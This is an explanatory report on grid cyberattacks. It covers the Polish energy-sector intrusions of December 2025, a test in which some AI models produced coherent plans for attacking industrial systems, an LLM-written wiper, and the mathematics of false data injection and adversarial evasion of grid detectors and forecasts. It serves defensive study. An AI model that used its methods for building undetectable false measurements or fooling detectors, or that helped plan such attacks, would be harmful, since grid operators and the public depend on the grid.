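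At two sites the intruder also disabled protection relays by deleting files they needed. The relays work independently of the control centre, but this did not protect them because the intruder was on the substation's own network. While a relay is disabled, another device further away has to clear any short circuit, which usually disconnects more of the grid.

### The two heat plants

The larger of the two plants supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Suspicious activity there began between March and May 2025. The intruder explored the network, took screenshots and mostly targeted machines with "scada" in their names, usually during business hours. In July they copied the database that holds the organisation's login credentials. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same intruder returned late in the year, but thought it likely.

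On 29 December the intruder tried to run a wiper across the whole network. Antivirus software missed it, but endpoint protection software detected it through canary files and stopped the overwriting on more than 100 machines where it had already begun. Canary files are decoys that trigger an alarm when a program starts to change them. The intruder recompiled the wiper that afternoon and failed again, and also tried to overwrite server disks directly. According to ESET, the wiper samples targeted ordinary computers and contained nothing aimed at industrial equipment, although other parts of the operation could have had tools for attacking it.

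The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, got further. At about 7 a.m. a steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system shut down. Maintenance was under way, so the company assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska opened a case because it knew about other incidents that day. The analysis took more than three months, and CERT Polska published the findings in August 2026 as *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

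The intruder reached the heat plant through a wind farm, whose substation had a cellular router connected to a private mobile network. The distribution operator used this network to exchange data with remote equipment, and any device on it could contact any other. The intruder scanned the network from the router, found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password, and used that controller to enter the plant's industrial network. CERT Polska had not seen this path in any earlier attack. It found the same open configuration to be common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad.

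The intruder spent a week looking around. On Christmas Day they connected to three of the plant's programmable controllers, the small computers that run machinery, probably to prepare for the attack. On the 29th they switched controllers into stop mode, set a password that kept the staff from restarting or reprogramming them, and disabled ten network devices. Their activity lasted from about 5:30 to 10:10, and near the end they opened the SCADA system's web page, most likely to check the results. The staff had started repairs at about 7:30, while the intruder was still in the system.

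They restored the controllers to factory settings and reloaded backup copies of the control programs. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor power. But the reset deleted the controllers' logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. The intruder had also damaged the controller used to get in so badly that a laboratory recovered nothing from it. Investigators reconstructed the intruder's route from network traffic, the mobile operator's records and a log that survived inside the wind farm's router.

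### Who attacked Poland, and what was at stake

CERT Polska found that the servers and routers behind the attacks largely matched the infrastructure of a cluster known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The cluster had a long-standing interest in energy companies, but no destructive attacks by it had been publicly described. The main wiper somewhat resembled Sandworm's tools, but not enough for CERT Polska to attribute it.

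ESET attributed the data wiping, but not necessarily the initial break-in, to Sandworm with medium confidence. It allowed that another group might have broken in first, since in 2025 it had seen such a group hand over Ukrainian targets to Sandworm. Dragos' *ELECTRUM* reaches a similar conclusion about the whole attack, with moderate confidence. ELECTRUM is Dragos' name for the group behind the Ukrainian outages of 2015 and 2016.

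In July 2026 the UK and EU member states blamed a different Russian agency, Centre 16 of the FSB, the Federal Security Service. Holyrood reported that the UK lists Static Tundra and Berserk Bear among that unit's other names, so the official attribution agrees with CERT Polska's comparison. It contradicts Dragos, and it fits ESET's view only if groups from two rival agencies cooperated. The European Union cited sabotage of more than one heat and power plant, but The Record noted that CERT Polska had not attributed the attack on the smaller plant, even after the July announcements. A separate culprit seems unlikely, since the intruder reached that plant through one of the wind farms attacked the same day.

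Accounts also differ on how much harm the failed attack could have done. According to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, it could have left 500,000 people without electricity. A senior Polish minister had earlier described a near-blackout for almost the same number. CERT Polska also gives a figure of half a million, but for the larger plant's heat customers, and says that losing all 30 renewable sites would not have destabilised the grid. A local power cut is still conceivable, because a city can lose supply while the national grid stays stable. But the UK announcement does not explain how the power cut would have happened, and it accompanied a sanctions package, so CERT Polska's more modest technical account is the better guide.

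### Interrupted meters in Canada and altered screens in the United States

Attackers can interrupt a utility's data without reaching the grid. In April 2025, Nova Scotia Power, the Canadian province's main electricity supplier, discovered intruders in its business network. The company said that generation and delivery were unaffected. Customers' meters kept recording consumption but could no longer send in readings, so the company billed people on estimates. The immediate harm was stolen personal data and disputed bills. Demand forecasts also depend on consumption records, so if estimates replace readings in the archive, a forecasting model later trained on it would learn partly from estimates.

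In April 2026 US agencies jointly warned that intruders affiliated with Iran were attacking industrial controllers that their owners had left reachable from the internet. The agencies reported changes to the controllers' program files and to the values on operators' screens. On 19 August they issued a warning about Siemens S7 controllers, the same product family as those the intruder had stopped at the smaller Polish plant. The April warning covered several sectors, so it is more evidence about industrial controllers in general than about power grids. The attacks it describes are still the closest of these cases to false data injection.

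### AI as the attacker's assistant

Investigators have found one sign that attackers used AI in these cases. At the Polish manufacturer, which had no connection to the energy companies, the intruder used a different wiper. CERT Polska concluded that a large language model had probably written most of it. One function had a coding style unlike the rest and contained comments that made no sense. It was evidently meant to save time by overwriting only about two-thirds of each file, but it handled files so inefficiently that it ran slower than overwriting everything. The AI may have saved the intruder some work, but it gave them no new ability.

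*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports a more demanding test from October 2026, in which the cybersecurity company Frenos examined how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. The models received information about possible targets and had to put together the steps to reach a given objective. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan.

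| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos counted as frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot cut off a misuser's access. The best open-weight model still failed almost two-thirds of the time. Oddly, three supposedly frontier systems did worse than a free one. They may have been less capable or refused more often, but outsiders cannot check because Frenos did not name any of the ten models.

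Frenos counted a coherent attack plan as success, and no model broke into a working plant. The models were also given information about the target, which replaced some of the reconnaissance that took intruders a week at the Polish plant and months in Ukraine. However, the company used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one might have raised the scores. He also expects AI to help most after a break-in, when it can take as long as it needs to map a network. Frenos sells security to the companies it is warning, so it gains from alarming results. The 90% figure is therefore best read as evidence that some models can now organise known steps into a coherent attack, which until recently required a specialist, and not as an estimate of how often such an attack would work.

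### Lost data, false displays, false commands and destroyed devices

The cases differ in what they would do to software that reads grid data.

| Interference | Documented cases | What software reading the data would get |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Polish wind and solar sites; Nova Scotia's meters | Gaps, or whatever fills them |
| Falsified displays | Industrial controllers in the US, 2026 | Plausible values that are wrong |
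| False commands | Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and October 2022; the smaller Polish plant | True readings of equipment the intruder has switched |
| Destroyed devices | Ukraine in 2015; Polish substations; the smaller Polish plant | Nothing until someone repairs the device |

False commands caused every confirmed power cut. Lost data and destroyed devices prolonged outages or left operators without a view of the grid, but did not cut power on their own. This difference reflects how the attacks were designed as well as what each method can do. In 2015 the intruders destroyed communication devices to prolong the outage, and an operator without a view of the grid cannot safely reverse a switching command.

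Lost data could matter more on a grid that runs on automatic estimates. When 30 sites stop reporting but keep generating, the operator's software has to estimate their output, and holding the last reading would repeat TenneT's error of 2019. CERT Polska did not report any such error, and the sites were too small to threaten the national grid. A larger fleet that lost contact in changeable weather would pose a greater risk, and the attacker would not have to falsify any data because the operator's own software would supply the wrong values.

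### No documented attack on a grid's machine learning

None of these accounts describes an intruder poisoning training data or using false inputs to mislead a machine-learning model. They cover only the most prominent cases, so such an attack may have happened elsewhere, but its absence here is some evidence that these attacks are rare. The intruders in Ukraine and at the smaller Polish plant could operate equipment directly, and a person who can open a breaker gains little by falsifying a forecast. Intruders also had few machine-learning controls to attack, since machine learning on most grids still advises staff instead of acting.

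The lack of cases is weaker evidence because the record is incomplete. Intruders routinely destroy evidence, as they did with the Polish firewalls, and staff at the smaller heat plant erased more during a sensible repair. Companies also disclose selectively. The Ukrainian victim Mandiant described remains unnamed, and Poland's second heat plant was not publicly reported until eight months after the attack.

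An attack on a model would be harder to notice than any of these. Even when a turbine stopped at the smaller plant, the company blamed its contractor. A poisoned forecast would be somewhat wrong, as forecasts are every day. An engineer who became suspicious would also face the gap in record-keeping that Wilden's expert described.

The intruders had the access such an attack would need. At the larger Polish plant they spent months among the control system's computers, and they searched cloud accounts for files on SCADA and the modernisation of industrial networks. CERT Polska documented theft and attempted destruction there. A small change to an archived reading would be harder to detect than a wiped file, because it would show up only if someone compared the archive with a separate copy.

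## False measurements that pass the control centre's consistency check

TenneT's load-frequency controller relied on frozen readings in January 2019, but the company's state estimation stayed correct because it combined readings from many independent meters. To corrupt the estimate, an intruder would have to get past the residual test, which flags readings that disagree with the rest. In 2009 three computer scientists in North Carolina proved that a coordinated set of false readings can pass this test, however large the error. Engineers had long assumed that seriously wrong readings would fail it.

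### State estimation as a set of linear equations

The state of a grid is the voltage at every node. Each voltage has a size and an angle, which measures how far its wave runs ahead of or behind the wave at a reference node. Engineers often simplify the calculation by treating all voltages as equal in size and all lines as free of losses. The power on the line from node $i$ to node $j$ is then

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{X_{ij}}$$

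where $\theta$ is a node's angle in radians and $X_{ij}$ is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Power is in "per unit", a scale on which 1 commonly stands for 100 MW. For the whole grid, the same relation becomes

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ the list of $n$ unknown angles and $e$ the meters' random errors. The matrix $H$ has one row per reading and depends only on which nodes the lines connect, where the meters are and what the reactances are. There are many more readings than unknowns, so no set of angles fits all of them exactly. The estimator picks the angles that fit best:

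$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}Wz$$

$W$ weights each reading by one over its error variance, so that accurate meters count for more. The residual, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, is the gap between each reading and the value the estimate implies for it. The test divides each squared gap by its meter's error variance, adds up the results to get $J$, and raises an alarm if $J$ exceeds a threshold. With ordinary random errors, $J$ averages $m - n$, the number of surplus readings, and the operator sets the threshold to give a tolerable rate of false alarms. After an alarm, the software typically discards the reading with the largest scaled residual and estimates again.

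### A grid of three nodes

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, use a three-node grid to show what the test relies on. Three lines of equal reactance (0.1) join the nodes in a triangle. Because each flow is a difference of angles, the angles cancel around the loop:

$$P_{12} + P_{23} - P_{13} = 0$$

Suppose the true flows are 0.2 on line 1-2, 0.5 on line 1-3 and 0.3 on line 2-3. They satisfy the rule, since 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

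An intruder now changes only the first reading, to 0.3. The loop sum becomes 0.1 instead of zero. The best-fitting flows are about 0.267, 0.533 and 0.267, so every reading differs from its estimate by 0.033. If the meters' typical error is 0.01, $J$ is about 33, far above 3.84, the threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate with one surplus reading. The alarm sounds, but the operator can't tell which reading is wrong because the three residuals are equally large.

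If the intruder instead reports 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the loop sum and $J$ are both zero again, because these are the flows the grid would have if the angle at node 2 were 0.01 radians lower. The meters agree perfectly, but the operator sees a flow 10 MW too high on one line and 10 MW too low on another.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on any grid. Let the attacker add an error $a = Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any shift in the angles. Putting $z + Hc$ into the estimator's formula gives $\hat{x} + c$, because the terms in $H$ cancel. The new residual is

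$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is the old one. If the genuine readings would have passed, the false ones pass too, and the estimate is wrong by exactly $c$. The proof puts no limit on the size of $c$. More elaborate methods of finding several related bad readings do not help, because all those Liu, Ning and Reiter examined start from the same residual. The test measures whether the readings agree with one another, and the attacker has made them agree.

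### From a false state to a wrong dispatch

Dispatch software uses the estimated state to calculate how much customers draw at each node and how close each line is to its limit. Operators usually have separate reports of large power plants' output, so researchers mostly assume that the attacker falsifies demand. In a load redistribution attack, the attacker lowers the reported demand at one node, raises it at another to keep the total unchanged, and adjusts the flow readings to match.

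In an invented example on the same triangle, a cheap plant at node 1 produces 120 MW and an expensive plant at node 3 produces 30 MW. Customers use 30 MW at node 2 and 120 MW at node 3, so node 3 draws 90 MW from node 1. Because the lines are equal, two-thirds of that power takes the direct line and a third flows through node 2. A third of the power that node 2 draws flows through node 3. Line 1-3 therefore carries two-thirds of 90 MW plus a third of 30 MW, or 70 MW. The expensive plant has to run because 70 MW is the line's limit.

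The attacker now moves 30 MW of reported demand from node 3 to node 2. The estimated flow on line 1-3 falls to 60 MW, although nothing on the grid has changed. The software calculates that the line has 10 MW of spare capacity, so it moves 15 MW of production from the expensive plant to the cheap one to save money. The control-room display then shows line 1-3 at its 70 MW limit, while the real flow is 80 MW, an overload equal to the 10 MW the attacker had hidden.

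Researchers find the worst such attack with a two-level optimisation. The attacker chooses the shift in reported demand that most increases the real flow on a target line, given that the operator's software will respond by minimising cost. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015) applies this method with a cap on how far reported demand may move, since a large jump would attract attention. In its tests, which used nonlinear estimation and dispatch, moderate shifts in reported demand overloaded lines when the attacker chose a suitable part of the network.

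To solve that problem exactly, the attacker needs the operator's generator costs and line limits. *Can Attackers with Limited Information Exploit Historical Data* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2017) gives the attacker full knowledge of only one part of the grid and uses a regression on past records in place of the rest. In tests on standard grids of 24 and 118 buses, this attacker could still threaten a chosen line. Both studies assume that the operator follows the dispatch software.

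An overloaded line doesn't cause a power cut immediately, because it heats up and sags over minutes, and operators often allow a limited overload for a limited time. The false state also distorts the results of the software that checks whether the grid would survive losing any one line, so operators could be running the grid without the safety margin they believe they have. As in January 2019, the damage would probably depend on what else went wrong before someone corrected the data.

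### What the attacker has to know and reach

The attacker needs to know $H$, which depends on the grid's layout, its line reactances and the position of its meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledged in 2009 that this information is generally hard to get. It also goes out of date when the grid changes, and operators routinely switch lines for maintenance. In the triangle, opening line 2-3 removes the loop, and halving one line's reactance changes the rule that the flows have to satisfy.

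The attacker must also falsify several readings at once. In a longer journal version of the work, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), Liu, Ning and Reiter counted how many must be falsified on standard test grids with up to 300 buses and 1,122 readings.

| Attacker's aim on the 300-bus grid | Readings to falsify |
|---|---|
| Any hidden error, at the weakest point | 4 |
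| A chosen error in one chosen angle, all others unchanged | About 10 in the median case, fewer than 40 in the worst |
| Chosen errors in ten angles | 55 to 140 |
| Any hidden error, using meters picked at random | More than 40% of all readings for near-certain success |

The grid's layout explains these counts. The test grids have meters for the power at both ends of every line and the net power at every node. To shift the estimated angle of a node with $d$ lines, the attacker has to alter $3d + 1$ readings: two on each line, the node's own net power and the net power at each neighbour. That is 4 readings for a node with one line and 10 for a node with three. Once the attacker had $H$, calculating the false values took between a fraction of a millisecond and a few seconds.

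An attacker who can alter too few meters for an exact match can still exploit the margin that the threshold allows for random errors. The 2011 article shows that this can distort the estimate only up to a fixed limit, whereas an exact match can distort it by any amount.

Visiting ten substations to tamper with meters would be difficult, but an intruder on the link into the control centre, or on its servers, would have every reading in one place. The 2011 article concluded that real-world constraints strictly limit these attacks and that they "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". That was four years before intruders spent more than six months inside three Ukrainian distribution companies. Access now looks like a weaker obstacle, but an attacker would still need an accurate, current $H$.

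Real estimators also use the full nonlinear equations, which include voltage magnitudes and reactive power. Doubling the angle across a line roughly doubles its active power but quadruples the reactive power it absorbs, so an attacker who changes only the active power readings makes the data inconsistent. To stay hidden, the attacker has to calculate the readings that the false state would produce, starting from a good estimate of the current state. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, built such readings for simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses, and the residual test flagged them no more often than genuine ones. The nonlinear equations therefore make the attack harder but do not rule it out.

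### Learning the grid from recorded data

Recorded readings can replace some of the missing knowledge. Every genuine set of readings is some state multiplied by $H$, plus noise, so a long archive shows which readings can occur together, even to someone who has never seen a map of the grid. In the triangle, a few hundred sets of flows would show that the first flow plus the third equals the second, apart from noise.

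False measurements built from recorded data never fit the grid's physics perfectly, because the recordings are noisy. Li and colleagues calculate that the mismatch is proportional to the attack's size and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded samples. Hiding an error twice as large therefore takes about four times as much data of the same quality.

Newer attacks use neural networks, especially generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to produce artificial data and the other to tell it from real data. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) traces the development of these attacks. Early versions used the linear model on grids of 5 to 30 buses, and in one, only about 55% of the generated readings passed the residual test until the researchers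 added a refinement step. Later versions use nonlinear models of grids with up to 118 buses.

Liu, Wu and Liu reproduced three of these attacks: one that fills in the full set of readings from a few, one that compresses and rebuilds the readings, and a GAN. Their attacker has historical SCADA records but no grid model, and can replace all the data sent from the substations to the control centre. On simulated 14- and 118-bus grids, the standard residual test flagged 1% to 5% of the false readings, about the same rate as genuine ones.

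These simulations leave out much of what an attacker would need. The networks learn to produce plausible readings, so the simulated attacker can make the estimate of the grid's state wrong but can't choose what the wrong estimate will be. Liu, Wu and Liu measured the change in the estimate, which in an example on the 14-bus grid was typically 1.38 times the change in the readings, but they did not examine how it would affect dispatch. They also kept the grid's layout fixed and used real demand records from Texas with simulated meter noise.

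Li and colleagues built a different attack that looks for shifts in the angles that barely change any reading. If all the angles in a region rise together, for example, only the flows on lines leaving the region change. In their simulation the estimated states moved by more than 5% while the residual stayed near 0.00005. By default, they assumed that the attacker could alter every sensor and had a large archive of clean records. They described the result as a stress test.

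This attack avoids detection by hardly altering the meter readings, which also limits the harm it can do. Dispatch works mostly from flows and demands, and where meters cover the grid well, such a change hardly alters the estimated flows. The effect on the angles was largest when only about half the meters on the 14-bus grid were reporting. Li and colleagues say that a 5% bias may cause a mismatch of more than 10% in voltage-sensitive load, but they did not simulate a wrong control action.

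### Protected meters, phasor units and altered lines

The proof also shows how to prevent the attack. A hidden error must leave unchanged every reading that the operator has protected from tampering. If there are $n$ protected readings and none of them follows from the others, the only shift $c$ that does this is zero. In the triangle, protecting two meters is enough. With lines 1-2 and 1-3 protected, the attacker can change only the reading for line 2-3, which makes the readings around the loop inconsistent.

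On the 300-bus grid, the operator would have to protect about 300 of the 1,122 readings, roughly a quarter. Protecting fewer can still rule out the attacks that need only four false readings, so the intruder has to control more meters. Each protected reading has to be secured all the way from the sensor to the estimator, because an intruder in the control centre can alter it after it arrives.

Phasor measurement units can also provide protected readings. They measure the voltage angle directly and timestamp each value using a satellite clock, so readings from distant places can be compared. A trustworthy unit at a node fixes that node's angle, which stops the attacker from shifting it. But an attacker can falsify readings from an unprotected unit. Li and colleagues therefore give their attacker control of all the phasor units to test the worst case.

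The operator can also change the grid so that the attacker's knowledge of it becomes wrong. Engineers call this moving target defence, and Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, the work of an IEEE task force, include it in their review of protections. Some lines carry devices that can adjust their reactance on command. If the operator halves the reactance of line 1-2 in the triangle, the loop rule becomes

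$$0.5\,P_{12} + P_{23} - P_{13} = 0$$

An attacker who still adds 0.1 to the first reading and subtracts 0.1 from the third now breaks the rule by 0.05. With the same meter errors as before, that adds about 11 to $J$ and triggers the alarm. Changing the reactance by only 10% would add less than 0.4, too little to distinguish from meter noise. Small adjustments catch only large attacks, but large adjustments push power away from its cheapest route. An attacker who keeps recording can also learn the new settings, so the operator has to change them again before then.

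Liu, Wu and Liu list secured communication channels, phasor measurement units and reconfiguration among the defences that need new infrastructure or changes to the grid. Software detectors appeal in large part because they avoid these requirements by using data the control centre already has.

### Detectors that look for readings that are too clean

The residual test raises an alarm only when $J$ is too large, and Liu, Wu and Liu found that the learned attacks make $J$ much smaller than genuine readings do. A network trained to minimise its average error reproduces the predictable part of a reading and smooths away the meter's random error. State estimation subtracts whatever the physics explains, which leaves mostly that random error, so the false readings leave a very small residual. On the 118-bus grid, genuine readings gave a median $J$ of 355, while the three attacks gave between 8 and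 16.

One remedy is to give the consistency check a lower limit as well as an upper one, both taken from normal operation. This detected 89% to 93% of the attacks on the 14-bus grid and 99% on the 118-bus grid, with false alarms on about 4% of genuine readings. At one estimate a minute, that would mean nearly 60 false alarms a day, so operators would probably want tighter limits and accept a lower detection rate.

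The method depends on the meters' errors being normally distributed and uncorrelated with each other. In a separate test on the 14-bus grid, its detection rate fell to between 70% and 88% when either condition was not met. Classifiers trained on the full list of residuals, with only 100 labelled examples of each class, recovered nearly all of the lost detections but raised the false alarm rate to between 6% and 10%.

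The lower limit does not detect the 2009 attack, which adds $Hc$ to genuine readings and so preserves their natural noise and leaves $J$ unchanged. Liu, Wu and Liu also left out attackers who know about the new test. Such an attacker could try adding artificial noise to the generated readings, which looks fairly easy, so the 99% is better read as the detection rate for attackers who have not yet adapted.

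### Detectors that learn the grid's geometry

In Li and colleagues' method, the operator learns from recorded readings which combinations are possible, as the attacker does. Their detector splits the data into directions in which genuine readings vary and directions that contain only noise, then flags readings that vary too much in the noise directions. Machine-learning software commonly rescales each input by its own average and spread, but flows rescaled this way no longer add up as the loop rule requires. Li and colleagues therefore divide each complete set of readings by a single number, which keeps the proportions between the meters.

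They compared this with four standard anomaly detectors on grids of 14 to 118 buses. An isolation forest failed at every size. Two networks designed for time series did about as well as the new method on the smallest grid, but on larger ones they were poor at locating the attack and kept raising alarms after it had ended. An autoencoder, which learns to rebuild normal data and flags what it rebuilds badly, did well on the larger grids in the linear model but did not respond on the 14-bus grid. Under the nonlinear equations, its accuracy fell at every size.

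The new method stayed reliable up to a meter noise of about 0.01 per unit, which Li and colleagues describe as typical of phasor units. Above that level, none of the detectors could reliably separate the attack from normal variation. The method also has to relearn the grid after a major change of layout. Li and colleagues attribute its advantage to the small inconsistency an attacker leaves when estimating the grid from noisy records. An attacker who knew $H$ exactly would not leave this inconsistency.

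### How the test data can flatter a detector

Many published detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of attacks and normal operation, and their reported scores are often above 90%. Islam and Shihavuddin examined how such scores arise. They mainly compared quantum with classical machine learning and found no advantage for the quantum models. Their finding about the data researchers use to test detectors is more useful to grid operators.

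Islam and Shihavuddin used a public dataset from a laboratory testbed with two generators and four relays. Its rows come from 15 files in which neighbouring rows are almost identical. When they split the rows at random, 46% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training data, and their best detector had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.905. This score balances missed attacks against false alarms and counts attacks and normal events equally, so random guessing gives about 0.50. When they kept whole files out of training, the same detector scored 0.594, mostly because it labelled normal events as attacks. Five earlier studies they checked scored between 0.89 and 0.94, and each drew its training and test rows from the same files.

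The effect of holding out whole days depends on the dataset. On the simulated grids, where rows have no near-copies, it lowered the score by only 0.009 for the 14-bus grid and 0.026 for the 118-bus grid. Detectors scored about 0.99 on these grids, which suggests that they can recognise a hidden error of the 2009 type when it resembles the ones they trained on. Such an error leaves the residual normal, but the angles and flows form an unusual pattern for that grid.

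Liu, Wu and Liu found that classifiers trained on the older kind of attack did much worse on learned attacks, which imitate normal operating patterns. The classifiers scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the older kind. On the learned attacks, the neural-network classifier scored 0.00 in all six cases, and the best alternative scored between 0.52 and 0.69. None of the learned attacks had been designed to fool these particular classifiers.

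### Inputs adapted to a detector

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can go further and make it the target of an evasion attack. (An attacker could also corrupt the labels a detector learns from, which is a form of poisoning.)

Most protection relays use only local measurements, but a line current differential relay compares the current at its own end of a line with a reading sent from the far end. If the two differ too much, there is probably a short circuit between them, and the relay disconnects the line. A falsified remote reading can make the relay disconnect a healthy line. Researchers have proposed neural networks to distinguish false data from real faults.

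In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays*, Saber, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025) attacked four types of neural network that detect false data sent to these relays. They used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how each input affects the model's error and shifts every input slightly in the direction that increases the error. The altered remote readings still made the relay trip, and the network classified them as a genuine fault. For some models, this succeeded more than 99.7% of the time. Training the networks on such altered examples made them much more resistant without reducing their accuracy on real faults. But that result applies to the kind of attack the researchers generated, and a different search method could find weaknesses the training did not cover.

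Islam and Shihavuddin tried a similar attack on control-centre detectors, but required the false readings to obey the power-flow equations. The attacker shifted each estimated voltage or angle by at most a tenth of its normal spread. On both simulated grids, a neural network that had scored at least 0.988 fell to 0.30, below the 0.33 that a detector would score by always giving the same answer. Random shifts of the same size that also obeyed the equations did less damage, but still reduced the scores of the two detectors reported to between 0.37 and 0.59. High accuracy on ordinary test data therefore gave little indication of how the detectors would perform after a small, physically possible change.

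The attacker in that experiment knew the detector's internal details, and keeping them secret gives some protection. Attacks designed on a neural network and constrained to obey the grid's physics had almost no effect on detectors built from decision trees at the larger limit on changes, half the normal spread. At the smaller limit, they had between a fifth and a third of the effect of attacks without the physics constraint. But an attack designed on one tree-based detector still worked on others on the 118-bus grid, so an attacker who guesses the right type of model needs less inside knowledge.

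A detector can also fail by raising too many alarms. On the laboratory data, Islam and Shihavuddin set each detector to flag about 1% of normal events. One attack, designed on a separate model, made three detectors flag between 92% and 94% of normal events and left a fourth catching only 1% of attacks. Control room staff would probably turn off a detector that flagged nearly everything, which would help the attacker about as much as a detector that raised no alarms.

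### Why physical law restricts the attacker

Researchers developed most of these evasion methods on images, where an attacker can change any pixel slightly, independently of the others, and still have a possible photograph. Physical laws link grid readings to one another. On the 300-bus grid, an attacker who ignores the physics can vary 1,122 numbers freely, but one who wants to pass the residual test can vary only about 300 angles. Every meter the attacker cannot reach reduces that freedom further. Nodes with no customers or generators also reduce it, because the operator knows that their net power is zero.

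In simulations by Islam and Shihavuddin, the residual test flagged every set of readings that they had changed without regard to the power-flow equations, including readings altered only by random noise. Many published attacks on grid detectors treat the inputs like pixels in an image, ignoring the equations that link them, so a control centre that runs an ordinary residual test before the detector would stop them. The test is therefore worth keeping, even though the 2009 attack defeats it.

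The restriction is weaker for a model that sees only part of the grid. On the laboratory data, the researchers altered the readings of a single relay and recalculated every quantity that the relay derives from them. A check on the relay's internal consistency then flagged at most 0.8% of the false rows, and two detectors performed worse than chance on all four relays. The data came from only one relay, so there was no loop of other meters to contradict it. The differential relay is an even harder case because a mismatch between the two ends of the line signals a fault, so an attacker has to create a convincing mismatch instead of keeping the two ends in agreement.

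Where the equations do apply, an attacker can fake only states the grid could physically be in, so the operator needs other evidence, such as recent demand, plant schedules or a neighbour's own readings, to tell which state is real. In the invented dispatch case, a sudden 30 MW shift of demand between two towns would be physically possible but hard to explain. No loop rule applies to inputs such as tomorrow's temperature or an electricity price, so when a model depends on them, the only check available is whether they are plausible.

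## Falsified inputs to forecasts of demand, prices and weather

The harm from falsified forecast inputs depends on how far they shift the forecast and whether the operator finds out in time to start more plants.

### From a weather forecast to a schedule of plants

*A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes Tao's vanilla model, a common benchmark for demand forecasting, as a sum of a long-term trend, terms for the hour, weekday and month, and terms for the temperature, its square and its cube. The temperature terms vary with the hour and month, since a warmer hour raises demand in July and lowers it in January. The model has 285 variables in all, and ordinary regression fits it to about two years of records. Neural networks typically also use recent demand and learn the shape of the curves from the data.

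A day ahead, scheduling software picks the cheapest set of plants that can meet the demand forecast for each hour with some capacity in reserve. If the reserve is a percentage of the forecast, a forecast that is too low leaves the operator with too few plants running and a smaller reserve.

Operators collect demand readings on their own networks, but they often get weather data from outside companies over the internet. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting*, point out that this weather data lacks strong cryptographic authentication, so the operator cannot verify that a value is the one the weather service sent. The US Department of Energy (2021) has warned that compromised forecasting data could leave a grid short of operating reserves.

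### The gradient method

A trained forecasting model is a function $f$ that turns inputs $x$ into a forecast. The fast gradient sign method, which Saber and colleagues used against relay detectors, finds a damaging change in one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $L$ measures the forecast's error against a reference $y$, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising each input would increase that error. The attack then shifts every input by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever makes the forecast worse.

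Small changes to a model's inputs add up when they all push the forecast in the same direction. For example, a model might forecast peak demand on a winter evening from 24 hourly temperatures, with each extra degree Celsius in any one of them lowering the forecast by 50 megawatts (MW). Raising all 24 by one degree would then lower the forecast by 1,200 MW, although no single temperature would look odd.

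A neural network's sensitivity changes as its inputs move, so the iterative version takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$\tilde{x}^{(m+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(\tilde{x}^{(m)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(\tilde{x}^{(m)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The clip operation limits each input's change from its original value to at most $\varepsilon$. The resulting changes can be more damaging and harder to spot than a single large step.

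Calculating the gradient directly requires the model's internal parameters. An attacker without them can estimate it by slightly raising and then lowering each input and comparing the two forecasts. That takes two queries per input per step, or 48 per step for the 24 temperatures. Some companies sell forecasting as an online service, which could let an outsider make those queries.

### Altered temperatures in simulated grids

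Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) gave an early demonstration using Swiss demand data in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. They changed only the temperature inputs, by at most 4°F (2.2°C), and did not need the model's parameters. This raised the average forecast error from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. When they fed the false forecasts into a simulated scheduling system with a reserve of 3% of forecast demand, the system had to shed load on 27–31% of the test days.

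A follow-up study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), also accounted for transmission line limits. The attacks were highly likely to cause load shedding on a 14-bus test grid. On a 118-bus grid, falsifying the forecasts for a limited area was enough to threaten the whole system.

The simulated operator in the follow-up chooses a day ahead which plants will run and cannot change that choice. If those plants cannot cover the real demand, the simulation counts the shortfall as load shedding. A real operator has most of a day to start other plants, so load shedding in this kind of simulation shows that the day-ahead schedule was inadequate, not that customers would have lost power.

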